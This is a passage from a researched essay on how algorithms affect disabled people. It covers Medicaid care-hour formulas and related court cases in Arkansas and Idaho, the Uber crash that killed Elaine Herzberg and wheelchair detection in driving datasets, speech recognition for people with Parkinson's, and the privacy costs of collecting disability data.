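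Seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017, arguing that the department had not properly told the public about RUGs before adopting it. They alleged that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, a figure that covers only the seven plaintiffs. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the state from reassessing them and cutting their hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order in November 2017, agreeing that the seven faced irreparable harm and were likely to win (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*).

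They won on 14 May 2018. Griffen found that the state's public notice had not mentioned the new method and that a letter had promised participants "the same services". He barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule. Within days, legislators approved the department's emergency rule. Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that on 23 May Griffen held the department in contempt and called the emergency "manufactured".

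The state Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two in April 2019, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, because the emergency rule had satisfied Griffen's order. By then the department had held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen had lifted his ban on 8 October 2018.

Griffen stopped the state from using the formula for just under five months because it had not followed the required procedure when it adopted the rule, and he let the state resume once it had. De Liban's own history of the campaign, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, overstates this when it says that a court threw the algorithm out. No court in the Arkansas cases ruled that the formula discriminated against disabled people, or against people with one disability compared with another, and a state could comply with all of these rulings and still give Dobbs 32 hours.

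The ban also did harm. By the end of August 2018, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting to be allotted care hours and 2,411 existing enrollees were overdue for reassessment. A department official said that in "several instances" people had entered institutions while they waited. De Liban knew of two people who had entered institutions because the formula had cut their care.

The duty to consult the public also gave recipients some influence over the choice of system, which an individual appeal could not. Disabled people testified before legislators, including Josh Miller, who was paralysed and had lost hours under RUGs himself. Two committees recommended rejecting the rule. Another panel approved it a few days later, but Kim Hammer, a legislator, told the audience that RUGs was "not the system we want", as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* reported. The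 state abandoned the formula at the end of the year.

### The replacement and a second dispute

In January 2019 Arkansas switched to the Arkansas Independent Assessment (ARIA). A nurse employed by the company Optum asks the questions, and an algorithm places the person in a tier that determines eligibility. The state proposed to calculate hours from the minutes of help a person needs with tasks such as dressing and bathing. This calculation is easier to understand and dispute than placement in a group with a fixed allotment. But the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agencies late to get Medicaid proposals* reported that the change was part of a plan to slow the growth of the state's Medicaid spending by $835 million.

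The new dispute concerned eligibility as well as hours. According to De Liban's account of 2019 to 2023, also titled *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the new system found 30 per cent of recipients ineligible. Ginger Elder, Benjamin Taylor and Jacquelyn Dearmore had each received between 30 and 33 hours of care a week. The state ended Elder's care and reduced Taylor's and Dearmore's. They appealed and asked to keep their hours until a hearing, as Medicaid rules allow, but the state cut them off anyway. Elder went without services for about two months, and Taylor and Dearmore for about three. The state called this a mistake.

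Recipients sued the officials responsible. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit let the case continue and held that recipients have a clearly established right to adequate notice before they lose benefits. Because the court was deciding whether to dismiss the case, it took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The state then settled for almost $500,000, De Liban writes, and agreed to fix the appeals process, explain cuts better and keep key statistics. This dispute, too, was about procedure, and the settlement left the state free to decide how much care to fund.

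### Idaho's budget tool

An Idaho case is closer to the argument about learned norms. Idaho fitted a formula to past records and used it to set a yearly budget for each adult with a developmental disability. The formula started with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each recorded characteristic. For one plaintiff, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before further adjustments.

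The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, examined how Idaho had built this tool. The state began with 3,512 records but could use only 733, because so many were wrong or incomplete. One region was under-represented. By the state's own estimates, the tool gave between 10 and 15 per cent of people an inadequate budget. The state answered that the average person spent less than their budget allowed. The judge replied that "averages do not negate specifics", which describes the problem of the norm and the outlier.

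He went further than the Arkansas courts and held that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process, because it took benefits away arbitrarily. He also ordered the state to write clear standards for appeals and make sure everyone who appealed had a competent helper. The defects he identified were bad data and a lack of testing, so his ruling supports the better-data view as much as the structural one.

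Idaho has been very slow to fix its system. The two sides settled in 2016, but the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, updated in November 2025, says the state has still not introduced a fair system. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. The replacement assessment also led to a dispute over secrecy. Lutz (2023), in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, reported that a judge had told the state to disclose the assessment's manual to people appealing their budgets or find another vendor. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* promises participants the highest budget they have had since July 2011, so the lawsuit has protected existing recipients well, even without a new formula.

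Missouri avoided some of this by publishing a draft of its eligibility algorithm in 2018, before using it. Osman and colleagues report that advocates, care providers and technical experts audited the draft and projected that more than half of existing recipients would lose their care. After negotiations, the final version cut off far fewer people. Osman and colleagues nevertheless reject "fairer" automation as a goal, because any such algorithm still divides people into deserving and undeserving. They want universal home care instead. Missouri's experience partly supports them, since some long-time recipients lost care, but it also shows that testing a formula in public can prevent a great deal of harm.

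### Medical frailty and Australian support budgets

US states are now automating a different decision about disability. A 2025 law requires many adults on Medicaid to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, starting by 1 January 2027. People who qualify for Medicaid through a disability are exempt, but many disabled people qualify through low income instead and need an exemption for "medical frailty". According to *Implementing New Medicaid Work Requirements*, a guide from Doctors for America, which opposes the law, a June 2026 federal rule exempts these people only if they are medically frail and their condition also prevents them from meeting the work requirement. Addicting Info's *Medicaid work requirements explained* mentions an October 2026 court ruling on the term, so the June definition may not be final.

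States must check people when they apply and every six months afterwards. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reported that states are giving some of this work to AI, and that people can lose benefits they are entitled to because of a small discrepancy between two forms. The federal rules let states accept a person's own word about frailty for the first year, but Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026) reported that at least six states are demanding documents immediately. A person who cannot afford a doctor may have no documents, and software that looks for frailty in medical records would miss that person however accurately it read the records. Arizona avoids this problem by accepting people's own word.

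Australia plans to use an algorithm to set funding in its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. In the critical article *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, Weisenberger (2026) reported in September that nobody had validated the algorithm and that Australia's medical products regulator had not approved it. Parliament had passed a law in August to secure the scheme's long-term future, and the NDIS then announced in *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) that some people's budgets would fall over the following 12 months. With budgets set to fall, validation would need to cover the dollar amounts as well as the assessment of need, because Arkansas could have ranked everyone's needs correctly and still funded too few hours.

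## Autonomous vehicles, wheelchair users and the privacy cost of better data

Autonomous vehicles are a good test of how much extra data can help, because the goal is not in dispute. According to Whittaker and colleagues, a pedestrian-recognition system trained on images without wheelchairs or scooters will probably fail to recognise the people who use them.

An autonomous vehicle detects objects using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classifies each object, for example as a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian, and tracks it to estimate its speed and heading. It then predicts the object's path, and brakes or steers if that path crosses the vehicle's. The vehicle may misclassify a person with an unusual appearance, or correctly classify a person who moves in an unusual way but predict the wrong path.

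### The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Whittaker and colleagues ask whether the bicycle confused the software and whether a wheelchair would too. The NTSB, the US agency that investigated the crash, published a record of how the software labelled her.

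| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
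| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The label changed several times, and each time the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been and treated her as a new, stationary object, although she was walking steadily across the road. When the label stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would follow her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

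The car had detected her in time. At 44 mph, or 19.8 metres per second, it was about 110 metres away at first detection. The hardest braking that Uber allowed was 7 metres per second squared, which would have stopped the car, once the brakes were fully on, in

v² ÷ 2a = 19.8² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres.

The software predicted a collision only when the car was about 23 metres away. Uber had also programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The company relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

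Missing data explains little of this. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, but Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for them. The norm was an assumption in the design, which supports the structural view. Uber's engineers could still correct it. They changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and they removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

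The crash also bears on a common reply to the 2019 report, that a vehicle can avoid an obstacle it cannot identify. It can, but only if it tracks how the obstacle moves. The software planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, while it was labelling her an unknown object. The plan failed because the software treated unknown objects as stationary, and 0.3 seconds later there was no room left to steer.

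The crash shows how a system built like Uber's could fail a wheelchair user. If the software alternated between classifying the person as "pedestrian", "bicycle" and "unknown", it would have lost track of their path in the same way. The NTSB did not test whether this would happen.

### A wheelchair that moves backwards

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, had raised the problem of unusual movement before the crash. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) describes her friend Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He moves faster than most pedestrians, looks over his shoulder and does not follow a straight line. Well-meaning strangers sometimes grab his chair at intersections and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus expected machines to interpret his movements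 no better than these strangers do.

Whittaker and colleagues recount a test that Treviranus described in 2018. She showed footage of a friend who travels backwards in her wheelchair to models designed to guide autonomous vehicles. All of them would have run her friend over. The developers said the models were too immature to recognise people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus came back to test improved versions, they would have run her friend over "with greater confidence". She presumed that the models had learned how wheelchairs move on average and predicted that this one would go the other way.

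Treviranus's test is an important warning but weak evidence. In the passage that the 2019 report quotes, she does not name the models or give the number of clips, the confidence scores or the training data. Nobody else can repeat the test or check her explanation from that description.

Her explanation is at least plausible, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a wheelchair will move backwards from past cases alone, using a standard rule that avoids estimates of exactly zero:

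chance = (backward cases + 1) ÷ (all cases + 2).

After 100 wheelchairs that all moved forwards, the estimated chance that the next one won't is 1/102, or about 1 per cent. After 10,000, it is about 0.01 per cent. The extra data makes the model more confident but less accurate about Treviranus's friend. Whittaker and colleagues describe this effect when they write that additional data only reinforces the norm.

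Adding 200 recordings of people who travel backwards raises the estimate to about 2 per cent, so a model that relies on frequency alone will still predict forward movement. But the recordings also let a model learn which signs go with moving backwards, such as feet pushing against the ground or a head turned over the shoulder. A vehicle that measures which way the chair is moving does not have to infer this from the way the chair faces. Well-chosen examples and better tracking might have protected her, but more of the same data would not have.

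### Wheelchairs in driving datasets

Wheelchairs are rare in the data researchers use. The nuScenes dataset, a widely used collection of driving scenes, has 503 labels for people in wheelchairs and 208,240 for adult pedestrians. The 503 labels represent fewer than 503 people, because the same person gets a new label in each frame. The dataset's standard detection benchmark leaves wheelchairs out of its ten classes, so a developer can get a high score without detecting any.

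*Argoverse 2* (2023), another driving dataset, does include wheelchairs among its 26 test classes. Its baseline detector did poorly on them and on several other unusual classes "despite significant amounts of training data". Researchers usually score detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the objects in a class without false alarms. In *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025), an older detector called CenterPoint scores 46.5 for pedestrians on Argoverse 2 and 0.5 for wheelchairs. A detector gets no credit in the wheelchair class for labelling a wheelchair user as a pedestrian, but the car could still stop, so the low score does not mean that a car would miss nearly every wheelchair user.

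Some evidence suggests that more examples help. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) reports that CenterPoint averaged 30.2 on the rare classes of Argoverse 2 and only 3.5 on those of nuScenes, probably because Argoverse 2 has more examples of each. But the two datasets differ in other ways, and an average over rare classes can hide a very low score for wheelchairs.

The best evidence for training on targeted examples comes from Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*. They filmed people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park, labelled about 28,000 images and trained seven detectors on part of them. All seven scored higher on people propelling their own wheelchairs than on pedestrians without aids. The best overall detector scored 72.2 for these wheelchair users, 44.1 for pedestrians without aids and 8.8 for cane users, whom the detectors often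 confused with other pedestrians. A wheelchair's distinctive shape can make it easier to recognise than a person on foot once a model has enough examples.

Those scores come from easy conditions. The camera stood on a four-metre pole, while a car's sensors sit lower, where parked vehicles block more of the view. Even from the pole, the best detector's average score across all classes fell from 56 for people in full view to 13 for people partly hidden. The people filmed were all graduate students acting as users of mobility aids, with three wheelchairs between them. Whittaker and colleagues had warned against letting simulations stand in for disabled people, and the students may well have moved as non-disabled people imagine wheelchair users do. The images can be used to train a detector to recognise a wheelchair, but they are a poor guide to how someone like Adam moves.

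Automated vehicles need more detail than a single "wheelchair" label to accommodate different types of wheelchair. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 images to test whether software can tell these types apart. Several models did well on clear images but worse on heavily blurred ones.

### Human drivers and the reverse Turing test

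The disability scholar Karen Nakamura calls such failures "reverse Turing tests", because people have to convince a machine that they are human, whereas in the original test a machine tries to convince a person. She argues that these tests can stigmatise disabled people by classifying them as non-human. A pedestrian whom an autonomous vehicle fails to recognise as human may be killed. The puzzles that websites use to block bots are a more everyday example. Some disabled people cannot solve them, and online labour platforms have rejected disabled workers for failing them or for working too slowly.

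Nakamura also points out that human drivers constantly run over wheelchair users they fail to recognise as human. *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA* (Kraemer and Benton, 2015) estimated how many pedestrians using wheelchairs die in crashes. No single record included every death, so the study used capture–recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. If one list has 60 deaths, another has 40 and 20 appear on both, the estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120.

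CMAP's *study examines the risk of road crash mortality for wheelchair users* reports 2.07 deaths per 100,000 wheelchair users a year, 36 per cent above the pedestrian death rate for the whole population. In 76.4 per cent of the crashes, there was no sign that the driver tried to avoid the collision. That fits Nakamura's account, although a driver may also fail to react because of speed, darkness or drink. The death rate is per person, not per mile travelled, so if wheelchair users make fewer trips along roads than other people, their added risk per trip is greater than 36 per cent.

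Autonomous vehicles could therefore protect wheelchair users even if the cars make some mistakes that a human driver would not. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers, and found that the driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. But the researchers counted all pedestrians together, so the result does not show whether wheelchair users benefited equally.

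Death counts will not soon show whether autonomous vehicles are more dangerous to wheelchair users than human drivers are. Kraemer and Benton estimated that about 528 pedestrian wheelchair users died in US car crashes from 2006 to 2012, or 75 a year, according to BMJ's *US pedestrian wheelchair users third more likely to die in car crashes* (2015). Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so there is about one such death per 40 billion miles. A fleet could be far more dangerous to wheelchair users than human drivers are and still drive 56.7 million miles without killing any. Operators would learn more from staged tests with wheelchair users, and regulators would learn more from crash and near-miss reports that record whether the people involved used mobility aids.

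### Speech recordings from disabled people

Speech recognition is a cleaner test of the better-data view because researchers can measure errors before and after adding recordings. Several large technology companies fund the Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois, which collects recordings of people whose disabilities affect their speech. The project's first release contained recordings from 211 people with Parkinson's disease.

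Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues (2024) tested a speech recogniser that got 3.4 per cent of words wrong for typical speakers and 36.3 per cent wrong for 42 people with Parkinson's. Further training on the project's recordings cut the error rate for the Parkinson's group by about a third, to 23.7 per cent. None of the 42 were in the training data, so the model had learned something about this kind of speech in general. In a 2025 competition that used a larger set of the project's recordings, the best team reached an error rate of 8.1 per cent, though on different test data.

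Contrary to the 2019 report, more data from the people a system fails can help a great deal. But in the 2024 test, accuracy was still far higher for typical speakers, and systems will have fewer recordings to learn from for people with rarer ways of speaking. The gains also depended on disabled people sharing recordings of their voices along with a diagnosis.

### What disclosure can cost

Whittaker and colleagues argue that this kind of exchange is riskier for disabled people than for most others. One participant in their workshop could not buy life insurance because of an anxiety disorder. In the United States, where many people get health insurance through an employer, someone who loses a job because of a disclosure can also lose medical care.

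Developers can avoid asking people about disability by having others guess. Workshop participants said that clickworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, label people as disabled based on "what is effectively a hunch". Relying on visible aids makes guessing easier but misses the many disabled people who don't use them. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) sorts photographs into classes such as "children without disability" and lists the aids it considers as wheelchairs, walkers, scooters, crutches and canes. A deaf child would probably be classed as "without disability", although a child who cannot hear a car coming is vulnerable in traffic.

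Software can also infer a disability that a person has never mentioned. Whittaker and colleagues cite a 2018 study that proposed detecting Parkinson's disease from search engine users' mouse movements. Early detection could help someone who asks for it, but screening everyone would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 older users have Parkinson's and that a detector is right 90 per cent of the time, both for people who have the disease and for those who do not. It will flag 90 of the 100 who have it and 990 of the 9,900 who do not, so only one in 12 flagged people has the disease. An insurer or employer who saw the list could penalise people for an illness they do not have, and those who do have it would lose the choice of whom to tell.

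Some disabled people cannot easily avoid sending data. The poet Jillian Weise has a prosthetic leg that records and transmits her movements. Technicians told her to walk an average amount and to "stay in the middle". She fears that her insurer could decide from the data that she has not used the leg enough to justify the next one. She does not report that this has happened, but the technicians' advice already makes average use a standard she has to meet.

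### Monitoring claimants, patients and workers

In 2019 the Trump administration proposed reviewing the public social media posts of people who receive disability payments, to check whether they were really disabled. Whittaker and colleagues compare this to the clickworkers' guesses. A photograph of someone dancing at a wedding may be years old, and even a recent one doesn't show whether that person could work a full week. People whose symptoms come and go would be especially easy to misjudge, because they are more likely to post on good days.

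Care recipients already live with closer monitoring. A 2016 federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act, requires states to verify Medicaid personal-care visits electronically, including the time and place of each visit. The requirement is meant to prevent payment for visits that never happened, but the records also show where the disabled person was during each visit.

A larger dispute began in April 2025, when Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), described plans to combine Americans' health records for autism research. After news reports of an autism registry caused an outcry, the health department said it was not creating one. In May the NIH and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid announced a research platform that would combine insurance claims, medical records and data from wearable devices, starting with enrollees who had an autism diagnosis. Such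 data could improve research on a group that medicine has often served badly. But people had given most of it to get treatment, and many autistic people objected to the research's aim of finding a cause of autism, an objection that more complete records would not resolve.

Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Surveilling Suitability*, trace workplace monitoring to at least the 1920s, when employers used personality assessments and lie detectors. They note that few studies have examined its effects on disabled people. Modern software can record activity continuously. An employer who tracks mouse movements only to measure productivity may still collect the same kind of data that researchers used to look for Parkinson's.

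### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest way to protect privacy is to collect less data. A car must detect a person in the road and track how that person is moving, which requires neither a name nor a diagnosis. Ahmed and colleagues blurred the faces in their images. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an indoor dataset of more than 17,000 images that uses depth measurements to protect privacy. The privacy objection is therefore weaker for pedestrian detection than for medical records or voice recordings.

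Removing names and faces from data protects outliers least, and the people whose data developers most need are often outliers. A condition that affects one person in 100,000 will affect about five people in a city of 500,000, and adding an age or a neighbourhood may identify one of them.

Consent helps when people can refuse without losing anything. Liu and colleagues had permission from everyone they filmed, but a test car on a public street records whoever passes, and a person who depends on a prosthetic leg may have to accept the device's data terms. The law also leaves gaps, since HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers insurers and most healthcare providers but generally not a search engine company that infers an illness from mouse movements.

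Even people who willingly contribute data cannot be sure how others will use it later. Whittaker and colleagues describe a French co-operative of people with rare illnesses who pool their data to understand their own health. They warn that sharing data this way would be riskier in a country that does not guarantee healthcare, where contributors could face higher premiums or lose their coverage. Developers cannot remove that risk by blurring faces or asking permission, but a legislature can by forbidding insurers and employers to use the data against the people who gave it.
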